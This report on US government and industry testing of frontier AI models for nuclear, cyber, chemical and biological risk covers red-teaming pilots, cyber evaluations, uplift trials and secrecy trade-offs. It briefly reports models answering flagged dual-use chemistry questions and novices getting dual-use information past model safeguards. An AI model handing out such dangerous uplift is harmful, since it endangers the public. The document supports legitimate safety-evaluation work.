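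The red-teaming began six months before Biden signed NSM-25 and seven months before the AI Safety Institute launched the taskforce. The NNSA and Anthropic evidently didn't need an interagency group to find each other, agree on terms or move a model onto a secure system.

There is no public evidence of later contact between the pilot and the taskforce, but it is quite possible. The pilot overlapped with the taskforce's first three months, some of the same laboratories may have worked on both, and the NNSA's experience would have been an obvious thing to share with the other members. Sharing it would be a real benefit of having a taskforce, since an agency preparing chemical tests could copy the method of turning secret knowledge into a shareable list. The pilot is the most detailed public example of a taskforce member testing a frontier model, and in it the agency worked directly with a company.

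### Computing, money and politics in 2026

Biden had given the NNSA until February 2025 to be ready to test AI models rapidly. In December 2025 it began a project with support from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' computer systems. The NNSA requested the money partly because its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats", according to the fund's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*. The agency had evidently been able to red-team Claude, but ten months after the deadline it still could not test models quickly.

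The Technology Modernization Fund is providing $28.4 million for a project with three parts: AI testing, a system for tracking wildfires near nuclear sites, and a tool for assessing radiation after an accident or attack. The fund does not list a separate budget for each part. The NNSA has committed $7.8 million so far, a little over a quarter of the total. A bill in Congress would give the Energy Department a much larger evaluation program.

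Secure computing has also improved. In June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, built with Amazon Web Services, that it can use for Restricted Data classified as Secret. It is the first cloud system approved for such data across the whole organization, and it connects distant laboratories and production plants. A system like this could let weapons designers at Livermore and Los Alamos grade the same model's answers. The uses the NNSA listed include engineering, simulation and data analysis, but not model testing.

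The laboratories also run frontier models for their own research. NNSA announced that Los Alamos had put such models on its Venado supercomputer in a partnership with OpenAI that also serves Livermore and Sandia. This gives weapons scientists practice with the models and a secure place to run them, both of which would help with testing. But the announcement was about using the models for research, such as analyzing diagnostic data, which is a different task from testing what they would tell a terrorist.

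A political dispute complicated the testing of Anthropic's models in early 2026. On 27 February, the Trump administration ordered all agencies to stop using the company's technology (PBS News, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). Trump gave agencies six months to phase it out. The dispute was about military use, not nuclear testing. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. But an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology (Salem, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

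A judge sided with Anthropic in its dispute with the military on 27 August, and a week later the Commerce Secretary signaled that relations were improving, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Back in Trump’s Favour, Says US Commerce Chief* (2026). Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said whether the red-teaming stopped during those six months or, if it did, whether it has resumed. The classifier presumably kept working, because it runs on Anthropic's own systems. The public can still use Anthropic's products, so a ban on government use is a poor reason to stop checking them for nuclear risks, but an order covering all "uses" makes no obvious exception for tests.

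Neither the NNSA nor the laboratories have published results for any model released in 2026. They may have tested none, or they may have tested several and withheld the results, as they did with the findings on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### The missing radiological tests

A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would kill far fewer people than a nuclear bomb but is much easier to make, so a model's help might matter more to a small group planning to use one. The Energy Department's duty covers both kinds of weapon, and Smith mentioned "nuclear or radiological risks" when she explained the tests of Claude.

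Almost all the public information is about nuclear rather than radiological testing. Anthropic described the classifier's targets as conversations about nuclear weapons development and gave no separate score for radiological ones, so poor performance on radiological devices would not appear in the published figures. Radiological conversations may be harder to classify because hospitals and factories use strong radioactive sources every day, and a dangerous question could look much like a routine one about medicine or safety. The NNSA's indicators also treat medicine as a sign of a harmless conversation.

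Secrecy is also harder to justify for radiological testing. The Atomic Energy Act's strictest rules cover nuclear weapons and the materials for them, and much of what is known about radioactive sources is in public safety literature. Independent researchers already work on the subject. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), a public proposal for measuring how much models help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, draws on a draft treaty against radiological weapons and a dataset about nuclear and radioactive materials that have escaped official control. The NNSA could probably publish more about its radiological test methods than about its nuclear ones, though a detailed list of questions could still be dangerous.

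### How much has to stay secret

The case for secrecy is strongest for the questions, the answer key and the marks on individual answers. The marks are sensitive because someone with little training can't tell a correct design from a convincing mistake. If the NNSA announced that a model had got a particular step right, everyone who could use the model would know that step was correct.

Some details have to stay secret, but the NNSA could name the models it has tested and say when it tested them, whether the versions had safeguards, what baseline it used, and whether a developer changed anything as a result. A foreign weapons program would learn very little from that. Anthropic has already published detection rates for a safeguard based on the NNSA's knowledge, apparently without harm.

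Whether to publish an overall verdict on a model is a harder question. A finding of "no significant uplift" would reassure the public. But if the NNSA published that finding for several models and then said nothing about the next one, its silence would suggest that the model did provide significant uplift. That would warn the public, but it would also alert anyone looking for such a model. The government could reduce this problem by delaying verdicts or publishing them for groups of models, though I expect some would still stay secret.

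Outsiders can already do the arithmetic on published scores, as above, and trace the funding in the Technology Modernization Fund's figures. They can also ask Claude ordinary coursework questions and count how often it refuses, although they can't see whether the classifier has flagged them. Congressional committees and the Energy Department's inspector general have staff with security clearances who could review the classified results and report publicly on whether the testing was thorough.

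The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" alone, and the objection applies equally to tests that outsiders cannot see. A better check is possible for the classifier, at least. Another developer could write new prompts from the NNSA's shareable indicators, including far more harmless ones than Anthropic used, and have the NNSA confirm the labels. Without anyone at either company needing a clearance, Anthropic could then run its classifier on the prompts and publish the false-positive and false-negative rates.

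## Cyber and critical-infrastructure testing

Testers can ask a model to break into a real computer as long as they own it, so they can measure many hacking skills directly, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out in its draft guidelines. A program can often mark the result without an expert. Nobody can responsibly ask a model to help build a real bomb. Hacking is therefore easier to test, which is probably why companies and governments have published so much more about models' hacking ability than about their knowledge of nuclear weapons.

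### Three ways to measure hacking ability

The simplest test is a capture-the-flag challenge, named after a type of hacking competition. Testers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system with a deliberate weakness. The model gets tools and a limited number of messages, and it passes if it submits the flag. Testers can adjust the difficulty by telling the model more or less about the weakness, and they can time human experts on the same challenge for comparison.

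Competition challenges are puzzles designed to be small, solvable and entertaining, while a real program may have millions of lines of code and no exploitable flaw. The institute considers the scores most useful for comparing models. A new model that scores lower than publicly available ones is unlikely to be much better than them at finding flaws in real software.

A simulated network, or cyber range, tests whether a model can combine many steps into one attack. The model might start with access to one office computer and have to find passwords, move to other machines and reach a protected database. Even a model that succeeds at each of 20 steps 95 percent of the time will complete the attack only about 36 percent of the time (0.95^20) if it cannot retry. The British government's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, uses both narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and ranges in which a model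 has to plan and carry out a long attack by itself. A range can make a model look more dangerous than it is if nobody is defending the network, because real companies have email filters, intrusion alarms and sometimes staff who monitor the alarms.

The test closest to real hacking has the model look for flaws in real software. Testers choose programs with known flaws, or insert some, and compare the model's findings with their list. This works less well as models get better, because a strong model may find a real flaw that isn't on the list, and automatic marking would count it as a false alarm. An expert therefore has to check the unlisted findings. If a flaw is real, the testers now know how to attack software that people use, and they have to decide whom to tell.

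No single test covers the whole field. The institute warns that skill at finding memory errors is weak evidence of skill at finding design flaws in login systems, and vice versa. Tests of social engineering (tricking people into handing over passwords or money) are less developed because they require human participants.

### One attempt or ten

The number of attempts testers allow can change their conclusion about a model. Suppose a model solves a task in 10 percent of independent attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so it will solve the task at least once in ten attempts about 65 percent of the time. Testers would conclude that the model usually fails if they allow one attempt, but that it usually succeeds if they allow ten.

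The right number depends on the attack. A criminal debugging an attack on a private copy of a program can fail hundreds of times without anyone noticing, but the first failure against a closely monitored network may alert the defenders. Accuracy also matters when an expert has to check every flaw the model reports, since each false alarm wastes their time.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which an average score over many tasks can't establish. A model that scores 10 percent on a set of 100 tasks might have a one-in-ten chance on each task, so ten attempts would raise its score to about 65 percent. Or it might always solve the same ten tasks and never the other 90, so extra attempts would add nothing. Readers can tell these cases apart if testers publish the results for each task, or at least the scores for both one attempt and ten.

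Testers also need to run enough attempts before concluding that a model can't do a task. A model with a 10 percent chance of finishing a long network simulation on each attempt would still fail ten times in a row about a third of the time.

Even a precise test score does not measure how much harm a model could cause. The institute suggests estimating how the model would change the number of attacks, their success rate, and how many people could attempt them. If a model automates work that takes up 20 percent of an attacker's time, each attack takes 80 percent as long, so the attacker can carry out 25 percent more of them in the same time (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25). The true effect could be smaller, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, or larger, because faster attacks may attract more attackers.

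### The joint tests of late 2024

The American and British institutes published their first joint test of a frontier model, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November 2024, the day before the taskforce's launch. In December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported testing a version of OpenAI's o1 for its biological and cyber abilities and its ability to develop software and AI.

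The American testers used 40 public hacking challenges to measure cyber capabilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 (32.5 percent), one fewer than the best of its comparison models. o1 solved 18 (45 percent), while the best of its comparison models solved 14. o1 solved every challenge that any of those models had solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them had.

A difference of one challenge is too small to mean anything, and a lead of four is not large. The scores may also be somewhat too high because the challenges were public. Still, the results were reassuring for their time, because neither model could solve half of the challenges, all of which human competitors had already solved.

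As far as the public record shows, the taskforce did not run these tests. US AISI and UK AISI credited the o1 testing to engineers, scientists and specialists on their own staffs. The testers had access to the model for a limited period and gave OpenAI their findings before the model's release. US AISI may have asked the NSA or another taskforce member for advice, but it could run the test without the taskforce.

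After the American institute became CAISI, it kept working directly with OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that CAISI had evaluated its models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities for more than a year, and that the two had also looked for security problems in its AI agents. That search tested how easily an attacker could take over an OpenAI product, rather than how well a model could attack someone else.

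Models have improved greatly since 2024. In spring 2026 the British institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 95 cyber tasks, and it solved 71.4 percent of the expert-level ones, according to the summary *AISI Evaluates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned in just over ten minutes, a task that had taken human experts hours. It also completed a simulated attack on a company's network in 2 out of 10 attempts.

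The tasks differ from those of 2024, so the two sets of percentages can't be compared directly. Two successes in ten is also a rough measurement, compatible with a true success rate of about 3 to 56 percent. Even a low rate matters, though, because an attacker who can retry after a failure needs only one success.

By September OpenAI had a stronger model, Astra, which it said had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's April 2025 safety framework defined this level, roughly, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company planned to release Astra widely but to limit its most powerful cyber capabilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

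### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview for similar reasons in April 2026. According to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, the company emphasized the model's unusual cybersecurity risk and at first gave it only to critical industry partners. A limited release gives partners time to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers get a comparable model.

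How much time it gives depends on the competition. By the start of May, the British institute had found that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview, and slightly better on expert tasks. Mythos may therefore have reflected general progress more than a singular leap, as Developments Today argued. That weakens the idea that one company had built a uniquely dangerous model, but it is a poor reason to think the danger was small, because it means that two companies had a dangerous model.

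The tests themselves give better reasons for doubt. Testers build a range so that an attack is possible, but a real network may have no route that works. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs a power station or a water plant. Neither point is very reassuring about later models, though, and the industrial-control result is for a single model from the spring.

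Limited release also stops working once someone publishes a model with similar abilities for anyone to download. UK AISI tracks this by running its cyber tests on the strongest open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI also tested. Such tests help governments estimate how long defenders have after a restricted release before any criminal can run an equivalent model without safeguards.

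NSM-25 was still in force when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, so CAISI and the NSA could each test it without the taskforce's approval.

### What the NSA and CISA add

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and protects the US government's most sensitive ones. Its staff know what a real intrusion takes, including parts that hacking challenges leave out, such as staying hidden for months. They also know which techniques foreign intelligence services use and which they struggle with. A model's ability to complete a step that currently holds back a hostile state matters much more than a few extra points on public challenges.

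Most of this knowledge is classified. In June 2026 President Trump told the NSA to build a classified benchmark and gave its director the authority to decide which models pass the threshold.

CISA helps civilian agencies and the companies that run critical infrastructure defend themselves. It handles reports of break-ins and publishes warnings about flaws that attackers are using. It therefore knows what equipment a typical hospital or water company has, how old it is and how long operators take to patch it. An NSA specialist might consider a model harmless if it can only exploit flaws from five years ago, but CISA would know how many operators still have those flaws.

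CISA can also act on a test result by warning the operators at risk, although it generally can't force them to act. Within the taskforce, it should be the agency that turns a worrying score into advice for defenders. But Biden gave it no duty to test models, and the White House left it out of the Super Intelligence Force in October 2026.

CISA and the NSA can want different things when a test uncovers an unknown flaw. CISA would normally want the software's maker to fix it, whereas the NSA might also see it as a way into a foreign network. Agencies make such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which they weigh the value of keeping a flaw secret against the risk to everyone who uses the software. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, considers the process biased. Taskforce members face the same choice if they use an AI company's model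 to find flaws, and a company may hesitate to provide a model if it expects the government to keep those flaws secret.

### Power, water and finance

NIST listed critical infrastructure as a separate domain when it launched the taskforce. It is worth testing separately because damaging a power company's equipment takes more than the ordinary hacking skills needed to break into its email. An attacker also has to understand the physical process, including which valves or breakers to operate, in what order, and how to keep the safety systems from activating.

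The taskforce has access to some of the best experts on cyberattacks against infrastructure. In 2007, staff at Idaho National Laboratory, one of the taskforce's ten member laboratories, wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands that disconnected it from the grid and reconnected it at the wrong moments. A laboratory with its own test equipment can check whether a model's plan would damage a real machine, which a purely digital range can't do.

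Attackers can sometimes disrupt infrastructure without reaching the machinery. In May 2021 criminals locked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the fuel on the US East Coast, and the company shut the pipeline down itself. A model that fails to attack industrial control systems could still help someone cause a fuel shortage. Failure in a simulation like the British one is therefore only partly reassuring, and testers should report how far the model got before it failed.

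Automation changes the risk to infrastructure such as water systems. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, many too small to employ a security specialist or interest a skilled attacker. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warned that automation could make such low-return targets worth attacking. An automated attack that worked on 1 percent of the 50,000 systems would succeed against about 500. A test that measures success against one well-built network would miss this risk, because an attacker could try all 50,000.

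Banks generally have far better defenses than water companies, but they depend on the same software suppliers, payment networks and encryption, so one flaw could affect many banks at once. Testing for this risk requires knowledge of how banks are connected, which the Treasury Department and bank regulators have. The Treasury leads federal work on financial-sector security and the Environmental Protection Agency leads it for water, but neither was a founding member of the taskforce. The Energy Department, which leads this work for power, is a member. CISA works with all three sectors and could bring in the missing agencies, some of which may be among the participants that NIST has not named.

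Public warnings have become much more urgent. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, told leaders in a joint statement to prepare for AI-assisted attacks, saying, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies gave a similar warning about hospitals, water treatment plants and other infrastructure (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of these companies have a commercial interest in the subject because they sell both the models and the defenses, but they have also seen what their unreleased models can do.

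### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Power grids, water companies and banks all rely on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Better programming can't fix these flaws, because they lie in the mathematics itself, so users have to move to different algorithms.

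The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. Those newer algorithms rest on different mathematics and are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies plan to finish moving their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

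The December findings are easy to confuse with Anthropic's earlier AI-assisted work on cryptography, but they are more serious because they concern cryptography that people use today. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, none of which affected systems in use. On 30 November the company released a theoretical attack related to the post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers judged it impractical.

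The government went public first, and its warnings were hard to interpret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director jointly announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. Experts quoted by Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they too wanted businesses to switch quickly.

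Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had "promptly reported these weaknesses to the US government", but did not name an agency, the institute or the taskforce. The NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office evidently knew by 2 December, because they announced the disclosures together. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, commented on 5 December in a statement that the White House circulated with the companies' statements.

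It is less clear what NIST knew. On 3 December NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian reads this as referring to the work Anthropic published on 30 November, not to the secret findings. The statement came from NIST's cryptography program, which is separate from CAISSI.

CAISI may still have been involved, since the companies could have reported the weaknesses through it. Two founding members of the taskforce, the NSA and CISA, did have the information. But nobody has publicly described the disclosure as taskforce work, and the companies found the weaknesses in their own tests, not in a government evaluation.

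The NSA also seems to have acted well before the public warnings. It had asked Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI-powered research on cryptography, and all three did, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post based on two unnamed sources. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. If that pause was a response to the same findings, the NSA knew about them at least a month before it warned the public.

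The agency is now considering lasting restrictions, including security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography work, a first look at any significant findings, and limits on what commercial users can do with a model in this area. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions because encryption is a "huge national security issue".

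Soghoian thinks stopping the research is unwise and won't work. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. He also wants NIST to speak publicly for it on cryptography instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from finding the same things. Both companies had paused by then, according to Reuters.

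Secrecy is useful here because a precise description could help other researchers, including hostile ones, find the same weakness. But it also creates a problem that nuclear secrecy mostly doesn't, because millions of organizations have to replace the affected cryptography themselves and can't set sensible priorities without knowing which systems are at risk. Once the most important systems have switched to other cryptography, the government could reduce this problem by naming the affected algorithms while withholding the method.

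The NSA's proposals would also change how companies test models. The three extra challenges that o1 solved in 2024 were ordinary cryptography puzzles, and the result was public. Given a harder cryptography problem, a strong 2026 model might produce a new attack on real systems. Under the proposed rules, testers might need clearances for such work, and the NSA would see any important result first. Cryptography testing would then resemble the Energy Department's nuclear work much more than other cyber evaluations.

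## Chemical and biological testing

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which governments can count and guard. Biological weapons have no such bottleneck, because the organisms occur in nature and the equipment is common. Lack of laboratory skill is therefore one of the main barriers for a novice, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Chemical weapons are in between. A treaty restricts the most dangerous agents and their ingredients, but factories buy and sell other toxic chemicals every day.

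US law has no chemical or biological equivalent of Restricted Data, and much of the relevant knowledge is in textbooks and journals because doctors, drug companies and manufacturers need it. AI companies can therefore hire chemists and biologists without clearances to write useful test questions and mark the answers. But it is harder to tell good uses from bad ones, because a graduate student and a terrorist with the same failed experiment may type the same question.

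Some of the material is still sensitive. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns testers that details that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, and that export controls may limit what they can publish.

### Why several agencies share the work

Expertise on chemical and biological threats is scattered across the government. Under NSM-25, the institute was to plan the classified tests with Homeland Security and the Energy Department.

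NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, and it sets safety rules for genetic engineering experiments at the institutions it funds. Its scientists can tell a routine laboratory question from an odd one and judge whether a procedure written by a model would work. They also have long experience with randomized trials, the method used in uplift studies. NIH doesn't appear to have described its work for the taskforce publicly, so these are only its most likely contributions. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, NSM-25 also required NIH's parent, the health department, to work with other agencies on screening orders for synthetic DNA and on medical countermeasures.

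Homeland Security's main contribution is information about threats. The department published a report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats in June 2024. CISA, its member on the taskforce, is best known for cybersecurity, but it also ran the federal security program for high-risk chemical plants until Congress let the program lapse in 2023. Its staff should therefore know which chemicals attackers would want to steal and how well plants protect them.

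This kind of knowledge matters because technical skill is only one obstacle to an attack. The institute also lists operational obstacles, such as buying equipment from suppliers who screen their customers, and motivational ones. A model that makes a project look manageable could encourage someone who would otherwise have given up. Question sets can't measure this effect, and uplift studies measure it only if researchers ask participants how confident they feel.

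Several of the Energy Department's laboratories employ biologists and chemists who already work on national security.

### DualChem

The institute says question sets on chemical and biological misuse usually contain hundreds or thousands of questions. It considers open-ended questions more realistic than multiple-choice ones, where a model can sometimes find the answer by eliminating implausible options. In joint pilot studies, the American and British institutes found that models did better on DNA and protein tasks when they could run code and use biology software.

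The most detailed public example with government involvement is DualChem, which Scale AI released on 28 October 2026. Scale had signed a research agreement with the institute in February 2025. Max Fenkell of Scale told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry when the company asked which area of national security to start with. He did not explain the choice, but one plausible reason is that outside groups had already built several biology tests.

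Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level expertise checked them. The questions cover subjects such as molecular design, synthesis and purification. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) says that CAISI and unnamed government experts advised on the scope and categories. Those experts may have come from taskforce agencies, but Scale did not credit the taskforce.

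Scale tested more than 30 models. They answered about 50 percent of the questions correctly on average, and the best reached about 67 percent. Models often identified a question as dual-use and then answered it anyway. When Scale asked them to rate how serious the risk was, their ratings agreed only weakly with those of human experts.

Scale deliberately chose questions with a legitimate use, so the high answer rate isn't alarming by itself. A model that refused them all would be useless to chemists. It is more worrying that Sehwag told FedScoop she had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship. If that is right, the models' refusals are poorly targeted, and making them refuse more would mostly annoy legitimate users.

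### What a question set can show

DualChem is useful for comparing models and tracking progress because Scale has kept the questions private and the top score of 67 percent leaves room for better models to score higher. Many older biology tests no longer have that room. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, RAND's Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many tasks are no longer informative. A harder group of tasks still separates the models, and recent gains are concentrated there. Researchers also expect these harder tasks to matter most for real risks.

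The score is a much weaker measure of danger. A model that gets two-thirds of the questions right might still fail on the one step that an attacker can't manage alone, or it might fail only on steps that any chemistry textbook covers. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that testers specify the attacker, what that attacker already has, and which bottleneck the model weakens. An average over 600 questions from several areas of chemistry does not identify a bottleneck. A written test also doesn't cover buying materials, handling them safely or noticing when something has gone wrong.

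Scale tried to fill part of this gap by also testing people. Participants with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32 percent without a model's help and about 48 percent with it, a gain of 16 percentage points. This is better evidence of added risk than the models' own scores, but it measures answers rather than laboratory work, and the participants weren't complete novices. Scale's announcement doesn't give the group sizes or specify whether the unassisted participants could use a search engine, and both affect how much the gain means.

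### How many people an uplift study needs

Suppose 100 novices attempt a task with a search engine and textbooks, and another 100 have the same resources plus a model. Ten succeed in the first group and 25 in the second, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. A different 200 novices would produce somewhat different numbers by chance. Statisticians measure this uncertainty with the standard error of the difference:

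√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p is each group's success rate and n is its size. In this example, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.25 × 0.75/100), or about 5.3 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95 percent interval of about 5 to 25 points. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95 percent of such intervals would contain the true uplift. The model almost certainly helped, but the testers can't tell whether it helped a little or a lot.

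With 20 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error rises to 11.8 points and the interval runs from about −8 to 38 points. The model may have slightly lowered novices' success rate or raised it from 10 percent to nearly 50. The result is inconclusive, so it does not show that the model is safe. Yet a company could truthfully report "no statistically significant uplift", and many readers would find that reassuring.

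Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many participants. The institute advises using enough people to rule out a worrying effect. It also suggests looking closely at the best performers, because an average can hide a few people whom the model helped a great deal, and one successful attacker may be enough to cause harm.

### Uplift studies in real laboratories

Los Alamos, one of the taskforce's ten member laboratories, ran a pilot with ten employees who had no laboratory experience. Romero-Severson and colleagues asked them to make harmless bacteria produce a particular protein. Five could use OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, compared with one of the five without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur about 26 percent of the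 time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less reliable.

The staff's observations were the more useful part of the pilot. In an earlier version of the study, a ChatGPT model that worked with video and audio often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. o1 seemed to avoid this mistake, but its long answers slowed people down. The researchers concluded that uplift studies should aim for detailed observation instead of statistical significance, because people vary too much. I think they are right if the aim is to learn how a model helps. But an agency deciding whether to warn a developer also needs to know how much the model helps, and a study of ten people can't settle that. The researchers all work at Los Alamos, so the pilot is evidence of a member laboratory's work, not of joint work by the taskforce.

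*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory near Boston on tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the novices could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other half could use the internet but not AI tools. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

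Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The trial showed no uplift, but it could not rule out a large effect. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

The tasks were too hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. By my calculation, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. The Los Alamos task was too easy. Most participants could do it without a model, which left little room for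 uplift.

The partial results favor the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through most of the procedures. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the result they had planned to report. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

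### Hands or advice

Some readers took the trial as proof that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill learned only by doing. Others thought the 2025 models weren't good enough. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a paper for RAND and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) checked these explanations against participants' notebooks and conversations.

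The reanalysis examined a task that starts with planning on a computer and ends with laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones, and only 29 ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. Bad advice had left many people with plans that would have failed regardless of their laboratory skills.

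The 41 percent figure may be too high, since people who planned well were perhaps also more careful in the lab. Still, the reanalysis weakens the case that tacit knowledge is the main barrier. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes, which suggests that a new trial would find more uplift, though only running one can confirm that.

Studies of computer-based tasks already show much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that the underlying accuracy was only about 5 percent without models and 17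 percent with them. The large multiple partly reflects how badly the unassisted novices did.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not getting the most out of them. Uplift could therefore grow as users gain experience, even if the models stay the same. About 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards.

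Testers can combine question sets with uplift studies. The institute suggests that developers compare a new model with one that has already been through a laboratory study, using inexpensive questions about laboratory work. A much lower score would suggest that the new model adds less risk. But frontier models usually score higher than their predecessors, in which case the comparison can't show that they add less risk. The trial in Boston took eight weeks, and its results came out six months later, when the companies had newer models. Before a release, testers would therefore have to interpret a model's scores using an older laboratory study.

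### The government's own results

The American institute, CAISI, does not appear to have published a biological evaluation of a frontier model since its joint tests with Britain in late 2024, although OpenAI has confirmed that CAISI tested its models in this area. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* says the organization briefed CAISI staff who were working on biology-related standards.

The taskforce's role is even less clear. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a news report from May 2026, described the taskforce as the body that would test companies' models for risks including biosecurity and chemical weapons. But the report also called the taskforce new, 18 months after its launch, so it is weak evidence on the details. As far as I can tell, no public chemical or biological test result carries the taskforce's name.

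SecureBio, an outside tester, has been more open than the government. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a biological assessment of an OpenAI model before its limited release in June 2026. OpenAI turned off its biological content filters for the testers, and SecureBio reported publicly that the model had beaten every earlier model on three of its tests. The government may hold more sensitive findings, but it could publish as much about its unclassified tests.

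The roadmap for classified chemical and biological tests, due in May 2025, does not appear to be public, nor does any account of the Energy Department's pilot project. The agencies had to give the roadmap to the president's national security adviser but did not have to publish it, so they may well have finished it. Or they may have dropped it when the administration changed, well before Trump replaced NSM-25.

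## The move into CAISI and the May 2026 testing agreements

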